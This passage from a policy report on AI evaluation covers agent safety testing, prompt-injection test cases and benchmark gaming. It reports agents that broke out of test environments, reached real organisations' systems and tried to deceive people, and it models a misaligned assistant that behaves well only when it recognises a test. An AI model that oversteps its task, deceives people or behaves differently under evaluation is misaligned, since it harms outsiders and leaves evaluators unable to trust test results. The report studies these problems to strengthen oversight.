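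The risk that everyday harms will crowd out others is a good reason to report each harm separately, with its own limit, but a weak reason to leave everyday harms out. Testing for bias with an existing question set takes few resources and doesn't use a virologist's time. Emotional dependence is harder to test because it develops over repeated use. AISI studies it with large randomised trials, and a trial lasting several months wouldn't fit into the 20 business days that the Code considers enough for most evaluations. Developers could start such trials before release and continue them afterwards, when the Code already requires them to monitor their models.

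<!-- Note for the editor: these points rest on general knowledge and need checking: the sizes of MMLU's files, WMDP, SHADE-Arena, the release dates of the three tests said to predate *Bench-2-CoP*, the UK government's February 2025 statement on the institute's remit, and the UK adult population. The inference that *Bench-2-CoP* included MMLU's training questions comes from matching totals (14,042 + 1,531 + 285 + 99,842 = 115,700); the paper does not state it. *Bench-2-CoP* uses 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, whereas the final Code has 14 and 10. -->

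## Testing AI agents

A chatbot can tell someone how to empty another person's bank account, but an agent with access to the account can transfer the money. Evaluators therefore have to test what an agent does as well as what it writes, which requires many more kinds of test case.

### Why agents are hard to sample

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its email, customer records and bank account, and asks it to pay the month's invoices. Whether the agent does this safely depends on its permissions and the contents of the inbox, as well as the wording of the request. The agent may have permission to pay any amount, or only to prepare payments for approval. The inbox contains other people's private data, which the agent could send to the wrong person. One invoice might contain a hidden instruction to pay a criminal's account, and the agent might follow it as if it came from the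 user.

The number of possible tests grows quickly. An agent with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible tool combinations. Testing each combination once in nine languages, with and without a hidden instruction, would take more than 18,000 runs for a single task.

Small risks also add up over a long task. If an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing something harmful at each step, and the steps are independent, a task with 100 steps goes wrong about 9.5 per cent of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. If it saves a password to a shared file in step 5, it creates a risk in step 40. A fixed script like the twelve prompts in the fraud test can't reproduce these effects, so evaluators have to build an environment that responds to the agent.

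### Why refusals in chat may not carry over

A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still carry it out as an agent. For example, GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious chat requests, but it refused none of the hacking tasks that CAISI gave it as an agent without stating a malicious purpose.

In a longer task, the harmful part often looks harmless or isn't in the request at all. A criminal can split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. The agent can come across a harmful instruction partway through, in a web page or file. A well-meaning user may ask the agent to post prepared messages without noticing that one contains a password. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much when the request itself seems harmless.

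Models also sometimes mention the danger and go ahead anyway. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that invented a false identity, used it in a simulated application for a US Social Security number, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. An evaluator who read only the agent's closing message might give it credit for the warning.

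### The institutes' third joint exercise

That example comes from a test of agents by the same network of government institutes that ran the multilingual chat exercise. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cybersecurity. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, so they didn't name the models.

For the first strand, the institutes tested a large closed model (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B) on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Most of the tasks came from seven public benchmarks: AgentDojo, AgentHarm, Agent Safety Bench, BrowserART, HarmBench, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Kenya contributed ten new tasks. Because public tests for agents were scarce, the institutes also turned some chat questions into instructions, changing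 "how can I do this" to "do this for me". All the tools were simulated.

What counted as a pass depended on the situation:

| Situation | Example | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Retrieve someone else's chat history | Refuses outright | Does all or part of the task |
| Harmless request, hidden malicious instruction | Read a file that contains an order to send private data elsewhere | Doesn't act on the hidden instruction | Acts on any of it, or refuses the user's request |
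| Harmless request that is unclear or risky | Email someone when several contacts share that name | Finishes safely or asks for clarification | Causes possible harm, refuses, or can't carry out the task |

Human annotators decided whether the agent had passed, and two further models acted as judges for comparison.

Model A passed 57.1 per cent of the English tasks and Model B passed 24.4 per cent, an average of about 40 per cent. Across the nine languages, Model A ranged from about 33 to 57 per cent, with its best result in English, and Model B ranged from about 14 to 35 per cent, with its best result in French.

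### How to read the pass rates

UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, contrasts the agents' results with a pass rate of about 99 per cent in the earlier chat exercise, which was the highest for any combination of model and risk. The equivalent figure for agents is 60 to 70 per cent, so comparing 99 per cent with the agents' 40 per cent average in English would exaggerate the difference.

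Seah and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data. They conclude only that the results may point to greater safety problems in agent tasks.

The definition of a pass makes the comparison even less reliable. In the chat exercise, many Telugu answers counted as harmless because they had nothing to do with the question. In the agent exercise, a model that couldn't work the tools failed if the request was harmless but risky. Such technical failures affected about 30 per cent of harmless tasks in English. Incompetence could therefore raise a model's score in the chat exercise and lower it in the agent exercise.

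Testing in Farsi instead of English could raise a model's score on some agent tasks. Model B did 8 points better in Farsi on leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian team that assessed the Farsi results saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and suspects that the models were worse at following hidden instructions in that language. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

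An agent's overall pass rate also depends on the mix of situations in the test suite. On English tasks about sensitive information, Model A passed 34 per cent of those with a malicious user but 84 per cent of those with a hidden instruction. Either figure could have been its overall result if the suite had contained only that kind of task. France's institute found the overall pass rate "extremely difficult to interpret" for this reason and recommended reporting a separate rate for each situation. The 84 per cent may itself be too high, because some agents copied the hidden instructions as ordinary text, which suggests that the instructions weren't realistic enough.

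The institutes ran each task once per model and language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50 per cent, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

Automatic scoring was less reliable than in the chat exercise. UK AISI reports that one judge model disagreed with the human annotators about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent, usually because the judge was more lenient. In one case, the judges rated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They also sometimes passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The human annotators counted this as partial compliance.

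### How settings changed the hacking results

The cybersecurity strand measured ability, so a high score is a sign of danger. Evaluators from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models, E and F, on challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The challenges came from Intercode, which has 79 tasks, and the harder Cybench, which has 40 professional-level tasks.

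The choice of benchmark affected the results more than anything else. With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in about 68 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 11 per cent on Cybench, and Model F in about 57 per cent and 8 per cent. A developer that reported only Cybench could have described either model as weak at hacking.

The evaluators then changed one setting at a time. They limited each attempt by the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, rather than the number of steps.

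| Setting | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | Doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | Raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39 per cent; Model F changed little |
| Tools | Removed the tool for system commands or the one for Python code | Slightly fewer successes, far more tokens used |
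| Instructions | Added guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Attempts per task | Ten instead of five | Little reduction in uncertainty |

(The report's closing summary swaps the two models when describing the effect of temperature, but its detailed analysis shows the drop in Model E.) Model F may have been less sensitive to temperature because its other settings already limited how random its output could be.

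These settings can still affect results substantially. Doubling the token limit made little difference because both models had stopped benefiting from extra tokens before they reached 1 million. A much lower limit would have cut off successful attempts, and a more capable model might benefit from a higher one.

Settings can also interact. Without the Python tool, the agents often found workarounds, such as starting Python through the command tool. But on Intercode this took 13 times as many tokens for Model E and 120 times as many for Model F, so an evaluator with a tight token limit might have recorded some of those successes as failures.

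Other problems probably made the models look less capable than they were. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Model F also gave up in about 40 per cent of its failed runs. It solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, and an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

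### What the EU Code counts as expected use

The elicitation rule in Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code is meant to prevent developers from underestimating a model in this way. Developers must match the effort that criminals could make, reduce the risk that the model deceives the evaluators, and make the test match what the Future of Life Institute's summary calls the model's "expected use context".

To match a criminal's effort in the hacking tests, evaluators would have to repair broken tools, restart an agent that gives up, and allow as many attempts as the criminal could make. That number depends on the threat scenario, which the developer writes.

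The developer also makes the first judgement about which uses are "expected". Under the Code, it must take into account the products it plans or is considering for the model, as well as existing products that use similar models, if it knows about them and can expect similar use. A company that sells a coding agent therefore can't justify testing the model only as a chatbot. But it may leave out a product that another company builds with tools the developer hasn't heard of. The AI Office can question the developer's judgement when it receives the report.

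This rule works best when the developer also builds the product. It is weakest for open-weight models, because anyone can connect them to new tools without telling the developer. The recitals of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) call for assessment throughout a model's life and cooperation with others in the supply chain. That gives a developer a reason to ask its business customers how they use the model, but the Code doesn't require those customers to answer.

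### Duties on the model, risks in the product

The evaluation duty in Article 55 applies to the model, but many risks depend on what a product lets the model do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that most rely on OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Testing those models thoroughly therefore covers part of the risk for many products at once, but it can't show what happens when a particular company gives an agent permission to change its customer records.

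One product Staufer and colleagues describe is HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses set up agents that run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with the agents, and the customers can't inspect the models. The researchers warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

Companies that build agents publish little about the agents' safety. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Only four had a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Products for businesses lacked information in 66 per cent of the safety categories, compared with 44 per cent for chat products.

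Perplexity's Comet, an agent that operates a web browser, illustrates the problem. It was among the most autonomous products in the index, and security researchers had found several ways to make it follow instructions hidden in web pages. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety test results for Comet itself.

These figures cover public information up to the end of 2025. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, and developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries before publication. Still, developers had published capability results for nine of the agents, so at least some companies evaluate agents and report selectively. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" with information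 about the underlying model, and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent built on it.

A model developer could reasonably test the common scaffolds and leave each product company to test its own permissions and data. But Article 55 applies only to the model developer, unless the product company also counts as the provider of a model the article covers.

### Agents that went beyond their task

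In July 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents had acted against real targets during security tests. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's staff first tried to defend themselves with a model from a leading American lab, but its safeguards hindered them, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A test that counts every refusal to help with hacking as a success would not show that safeguards can also hinder defenders.

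OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. One model continued after identifying its target as real, while the newest stopped, though Anthropic cautions that this wasn't a controlled comparison. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider review traced all the cases to tests built by the same partner.

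The third disclosure was AISI's report on its own cyber challenge. The agents took unsanctioned actions, including trying to deceive real people into accepting harmful code, although the institute found no resulting harm. Faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible to solve by permitted means. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the information they needed.

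Agents also exceed their instructions in ordinary use. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intentions. METR took 24 of them from public documents and believes most of those happened in real use. Twenty-one of those 24 appear in Anthropic's system cards, which probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes rather than how badly its agents behave. More than half of the 44 cases involved some deception, but routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

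### Would the required tests have covered this?

The EU Code covers these incidents in principle, because developers must always examine cyberattacks and loss of control. But it doesn't specify a test of whether an agent stays within its task when a forbidden route is available. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI happened during tests of hacking ability and were discovered through security monitoring and reviews of the runs, not through the scores.

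California's SB 53 counts an agent's unsupervised attack on a company as a catastrophic risk only if the attack could reach the law's thresholds for casualties or property damage. A developer could therefore test for attacks on that scale and ignore smaller ones.

The results of any such test would depend heavily on the conditions chosen. Agents overstepped in about 8 per cent of AISI's runs, but in only 0.004 per cent of those that Anthropic first reviewed. The models and tasks differed, so the rates aren't a fair comparison of safety. 300 runs without overstepping in a sealed environment wouldn't show what the same agent does with open internet access and a task it can't solve. Evaluators would have to vary the agent's access, the difficulty of the task and what the instructions forbid.

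They would also have to keep the runs separate. In AISI's test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The usual calculation of how much 300 clean runs prove assumes that one run can't affect another.

Appendix 3.2 makes this harder because it pushes developers towards realistic tools and strong elicitation. AISI and Anthropic had each switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, which also removed protection for outsiders. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a test. Sealing the environment more tightly would protect outsiders better, but evaluators would then have to simulate the websites, accounts and people the agent will encounter after release.

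<!-- Note for the editor: (1) The account of how Appendix 3.2 defines "expected use" (products planned or considered, and known products using similar models) rests on general knowledge of the Code, because the sources held only a summary. Check it against the official text. (2) The joint exercise report gives Model A's overall English pass rate as 57.1% in its Farsi appendix and 60% in its French one. This section uses 57.1%, which matches the report's main findings. The 34% and 84% figures come from the French appendix. (3) OpenAI's own report on the July incident was not among the sources, so that account relies on Anthropic's description and an excerpt from Fortune. -->

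## How tests known in advance are gamed

A well-chosen test can stop being informative once developers know what it contains. Gaming means raising a test result without equally improving what the test is meant to measure. Some gaming is deliberate, but much of it results from ordinary work towards a known target. A model can also behave differently in a test without anyone planning it.

| Route | What somebody has to know | What trace it leaves |
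|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | Nothing, if the items are already on the web | Overlap, which only the holder of the training data can fully check |
| Training for the kind of task tested | The subject and format of the test | An advantage that shrinks when every model gets the same practice |
| Testing many variants and keeping the best | Each variant's score | A log of attempts, if an outsider runs the test |
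| Submitting a special version | Which version the evaluators will get | Different answers from the released version |
| Choosing which tests to report | The results | Usually none outside the company |
| The model recognising the test | Cues that separate tests from real use | Sometimes a remark in the model's written reasoning |

Most of the evidence comes from public rankings and research benchmarks, where nobody risks a fine or a blocked release.

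### Test items in the training data

When test items end up in a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. It can easily happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, including public tests and their answers. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had got into GPT-4's training data, and the Llama 2 report identified similar problems. A model that has seen the answers can score well and still fail on new questions of the same kind.

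Searching for exact copies finds only some of the overlap between training data and test items. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists other ways test content reaches a model, such as paraphrased questions, datasets derived from a benchmark, and training examples that nearly duplicate test items.

A thorough check for overlap between training and test data takes some work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes one that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It searched for identical passages and near-duplicates, and also compared meaning. Outsiders can rarely repeat such a check because they don't have the training data.

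In a mandated evaluation, the effect of contamination depends on what the test measures. If questions about pathogens leak into the training data with their answers, the model looks more dangerous, which the developer doesn't want. If harmful requests leak with refusals, the model looks safer, but it may still comply with slightly different requests. A regulator should therefore worry more about leaks from tests of safeguards than about leaks from tests of dangerous knowledge.

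### Training for the kind of task tested

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures how much this matters by testing 56 models on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions and GSM8K's school mathematics problems. Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing.

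The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice, with about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each test, too little to distinguish from chance. Most of their apparent advantage seems to have come from earlier practice at similar tasks.

Another experiment makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead when the researchers scored models by the probability they assigned to each possible answer. The newer models had a large lead when the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. If they had memorised the answers, they should have done better in both formats.

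Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that this kind of training is "not a malpractice", and it needn't be meant to mislead. For example, Google and Meta chose the training data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures improved benchmark results. It becomes a problem when someone treats the score as evidence of a broader ability.

Tests of dangerous capabilities can underestimate a model that has not been trained for them. Some older models scored no better than guessing before such training and gained more than ten points after it. An evaluator who skips the training might clear a model that a criminal could cheaply improve. Differences in this training could also distort the lightweight benchmark comparisons used to exempt some models under the EU Code.

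Training can raise a model's score on one test without helping much on others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different amounts of data from Arena, the voting site then called Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The extra data did little to improve performance on other tasks.

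LMArena, the organisation behind the ranking, objected that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues answer this in part by citing a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard and Arena. But a correlation across existing models might not hold once developers train for one of the tests, so the size of the gain on Arena remains uncertain.

### Testing many variants and keeping the best

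Before a release, a company can anonymously enter several variants of a model in Arena and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, plus 16 on a separate ranking for models that process images. Google had ten on the main ranking between January and March. The researchers found none from academic labs.

Every score contains some luck, and the highest of several scores tends to contain more good luck than a single one. If $\hat{\beta}_k$ is the measured score of variant $k$, and all $N$ variants are equally good, then for two or more variants

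$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat{\beta}_1, \ldots, \hat{\beta}_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat{\beta}_k]$$

To show this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical models have overlapping margins of error. It says that any developer may test variants, under a policy it published in March 2024. It also rejects Singh and colleagues' simulation, which estimated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, because the researchers chose the spread between variants themselves. LMArena estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and that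 it fades as new votes come in.

The difference between the identical models could be noise, as LMArena says, but a company that keeps the higher score benefits from that noise. With a margin of error of 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes reduce the margin and therefore the gain, which is why the two sides' figures can differ so much.

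If the variants really differ, choosing the best one may be good product development. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the winner is the variant Arena's voters prefer, and other people may want something else. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that tests like Arena are often skewed towards uses that aren't what "any normal person does in your product".

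Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and LMArena is defending its main product. As a remedy, Singh and colleagues would make every score permanent and public, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time. LMArena instead said it would mark a score as "provisional" if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and remove the label once 2,000 new votes had come in after the release.

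New votes gradually correct a lucky score on Arena, but a mandated evaluation usually ends once it reaches a verdict. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If its developer tests 27 equally bad variants with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 94 per cent. When the developer runs its own tests, as EU law allows, no outside operator has a record of the other 26 variants.

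### Submitting a version that differs from the released one

In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1,417 on Arena, putting it in second place. Researchers then noticed in Meta's documentation that the company had entered an unreleased "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, as The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. According to The Verge, the entry didn't explicitly break the site's rules.

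LMArena published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Llama 4. The model's answers tended to be long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. After a statistical correction for style, it dropped from second place to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which also notes that neighbouring models' scores often differed only slightly.

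As far as the correction for style could measure, only a few places of the fall came from how the experimental version presented its answers. The larger drop came from testing a different model. A developer choosing a model for an app could learn little from the first score, because the model that earned it wasn't available.

Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

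It can also be unclear which version of a model was tested, even when nobody is trying to gain an advantage. Claude Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 per cent of tasks in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, which counted the older model's answers in Fable's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

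Both of Vals AI's methods are defensible because they measure different things. A customer wants to know how well the whole service works, including its fallback. A regulator who worries that someone might bypass the safeguards needs a test of Fable 5 without them. A verdict should therefore specify the exact version and safeguards it covers, and somebody should check that the company releases the same combination.

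### Choosing which tests to report

A company can mislead people by publishing only its best results, even if they are all accurate. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its rival overall, but the gap between them varies randomly across benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the company runs 20 benchmarks and reports the five where its model compares best, the model will appear about 3.6 points better than its rival on average.

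LMArena publishes scores only for publicly available models, so the results of variants that a company abandons stay private. Outside tests sometimes reveal how much selection matters. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, were less flattering than DeepSeek's own. The difference alone doesn't prove that DeepSeek hid anything, since two honest evaluators can choose different tests.

California's and New York's disclosure rules make it riskier for a company to hide a completed test, but no riskier to skip one it expects to go badly. Outsiders could see this kind of selection only if the company announced its tests before it had the results.

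### Does this carry over to legal tests?

A higher rank on Arena brings publicity, but a legal test can decide whether a company may sell its product at all, so the reward for a good result is larger. The penalties for gaming it are larger too. Meta's entry in Arena led to a public rebuke and a change of policy, while a company that misleads a regulator about which model it tested could be fined.

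These penalties should deter some ways of gaming a test more than others. A developer that secretly submitted a special version of its model would have to make a false or misleading statement, which investigators could later disprove by testing the released model. Training for a test's format, trying several variants and choosing favourable benchmarks can all be legal, so the threat of a fine does little to prevent them. These three practices seem the most likely to carry over from public rankings to mandated evaluations.

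Some tests required by law are also easier to prepare for than Arena, where strangers write the prompts. Under the EU, state and Chinese rules, developers choose or write most of the questions. No public evidence shows that companies have trained models on these questions, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if they had.

Legal penalties don't always deter even blatant gaming. Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognised when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test and reduced its emissions until the test ended. Regulators had chosen the test and the company faced large fines, but it knew the procedure in detail. The US Environmental Protection Agency exposed the deception in 2015, after outside researchers measured much higher emissions on the road than in the test.

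Volkswagen's intent was clear, but intent is often hard to establish in AI. An inflated score makes the verdict equally wrong whether it comes from a plan to deceive or from engineers who picked the training data that worked best. A regulator should therefore check for inflated scores even when it suspects no one, and consider intent when it decides on a penalty. Concealment is probably the best evidence of intent. Meta did disclose its special version, though in documentation that few people read.

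### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test. AI models can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, because their training text includes descriptions of AI tests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo Research, reported a rise from 1–2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 20.6 per cent for an experimental model.

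Another method is to show a model records of conversations and ask which ones come from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It summarised the answers using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. An AUROC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect recognition.

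The table combines their results with earlier ones that they cite.

| Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning mentions evaluation, in Apollo's tests for scheming | Up to a third of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning mentions evaluation, from early to late in training | From 20% to 80% |
| Nine models, 2025 | Telling tests from real use (AUROC) | Up to 0.83; up to 0.95 for agent tasks |
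| Twelve models, 2026 | Telling tests from real use (AUROC) | 0.76 to 0.89 |

These figures don't form a single trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate is 1–2 per cent in one source and up to a third in another, presumably because the tests differed. *Comparative analysis of black box methods* also questions whether studies with such varied methods all measure the same thing. The trend is clearer in the study by Li and colleagues, where the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

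Even the best model in that study, Claude Opus 4.6, put the wrong record first in about 11 per cent of such pairs. The researchers also asked the models directly, which shows what they can recognise when prompted but not how often they consider the question during a test or whether they then act differently.

The choice of questions and records also affects the result. Using the same questions for every model understated some models' awareness by up to 0.08. All the models rated real conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini, so a model could seem better or worse at spotting tests depending on which model's conversations the researchers used.

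A model may be aware that it is being evaluated without saying so. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned evaluation in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware of it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness and didn't always put it into words. Anthropic also found significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

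### Does recognition change behaviour?

Some experiments alter a model's internal activity to make it more or less likely to treat a situation as a test, then compare its behaviour. Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers reduced this awareness of being tested and decreased when they strengthened it. An ordinary test would therefore have made that model look safer than it was.

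Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if there seem to be no real consequences. An evaluator who finds signs of test awareness can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from the model's safety score, because the evaluator may not know whether the score is too high or too low.

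In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish the full results of a test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it was being tested. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three extreme scenarios, in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic said of the model's behaviour that "we do not trust it to be representative" of real situations of this kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because the variants were similar, Anthropic assumed that the model recognised the tests even when it did not say so.

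That was a reasonable response to a doubtful result, but it left a gap in the safety evidence for a model the company released anyway. A mandated evaluation would need a rule for such cases. If a developer may discard a result because the model detected the test, it should have to find other evidence about the same risk.

### Why a recognisable test says little

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the stakes with a simple game. A company has built a coding assistant that has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write code with security holes. The company gives it 1,000 tests and releases it only if every answer is secure. After release, customers use it 10,000 times.

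The value of the tests depends on how a misaligned assistant behaves:

| Behaviour of a misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all tests | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Unsafe answers after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes unsafe code 1% of the time, in tests and in use | 0.004% | About 1 in 23,000 | 100 |
| Can't tell tests from use, and chooses its rate strategically | 37% | 27% | 10 |
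| Always recognises a test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

The reasoning behind the first row is the same as in the earlier calculation for 300 clean cases, so passing all 1,000 tests is strong evidence that the assistant is safe.

In the second row, the assistant has to use the same rate of unsafe answers, $p$, in tests and in real use. It gains only from unsafe answers after release, so its expected gain is

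$$(1-p)^{1000} \times 10{,}000\,p$$

The expected damage is the assistant's chance of passing the tests multiplied by the number of unsafe answers it gives if it passes. A higher rate of unsafe answers does more damage after release but makes release less likely. The rate that maximises expected damage is 1 in 1,001. At that rate, the tests catch the assistant 63 per cent of the time, and if it passes, it behaves well in nearly all real cases.

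In the last row, the assistant writes secure code in every test and unsafe code in every real use. Safe and misaligned assistants both always pass, so the company would learn nothing even from a million tests of this kind. The calculation for clean cases doesn't apply here because it assumes that the model fails as often in the test as in real use.

Real models fall between the last two rows because they recognise some tests but not all. Kovařík and colleagues show that more tests don't always help in this case either. If real use often contains unmistakable signs that it is real, a misaligned model can treat every case without them as a possible test. It would then pass any number of tests and still cause harm after release.

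The game is greatly simplified: the 50 per cent is an assumption, the misaligned assistant pursues one goal consistently, and the evaluator notices every unsafe answer, which real evaluators don't. Experiments have found that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that a released model follows such a strategy. The game is more useful for checking what a clean result can prove than for predicting what current models will do.

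Some tests remain useful even when the model recognizes them. A model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may have held back. Under a rule that permits release below a certain level of capability, the company relies on the low score to justify release.

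<!-- Note for the editor: (1) Three points rest on general knowledge and need checking: the road measurements that preceded the Volkswagen case, the statement that misleading a regulator about the tested model could lead to a fine, and Hobbhahn's position at Apollo Research. (2) *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two figures for its simulation: about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text, and about 100 points for ten in a section summary. This section uses the first. (3) The rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the table come from *EvalDetectBench*'s summary of earlier work and should be checked against the originals. -->

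## Secret, random and regularly renewed tests

Most ways of gaming a test depend on knowing something about it in advance. Evaluators can make gaming harder by keeping the questions secret, drawing them at random or replacing them regularly. Under some conditions, these methods also give a developer a reason to improve its model on tasks that the evaluator has never thought of.

### A game between an evaluator and a developer

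Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, describe testing as a game with two players. A "task" in their model can be anything from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. If $f(\theta)$ is the score of model $\theta$ on task $f$, and $\mu(f)$ is the weight that society gives to that task, the model's value to society is

$$u(\theta) = \sum_f \mu(f)\, f(\theta)$$

The weights add up to 1. The evaluator wants this value to be as high as possible, but knows only some of the tasks. The developer knows a different set, possibly a larger one, and cares only about the published score. First the evaluator announces how it will choose the tasks and calculate the score. The developer then chooses a model, and finally the evaluator runs the test.

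If the evaluator publishes the exact tasks, only those tasks affect the score, so the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever a published set leaves something out, the developer's best choice can differ from the best model for society. They construct such a case by supposing that one omitted task matters a great deal and that a different model does it best.

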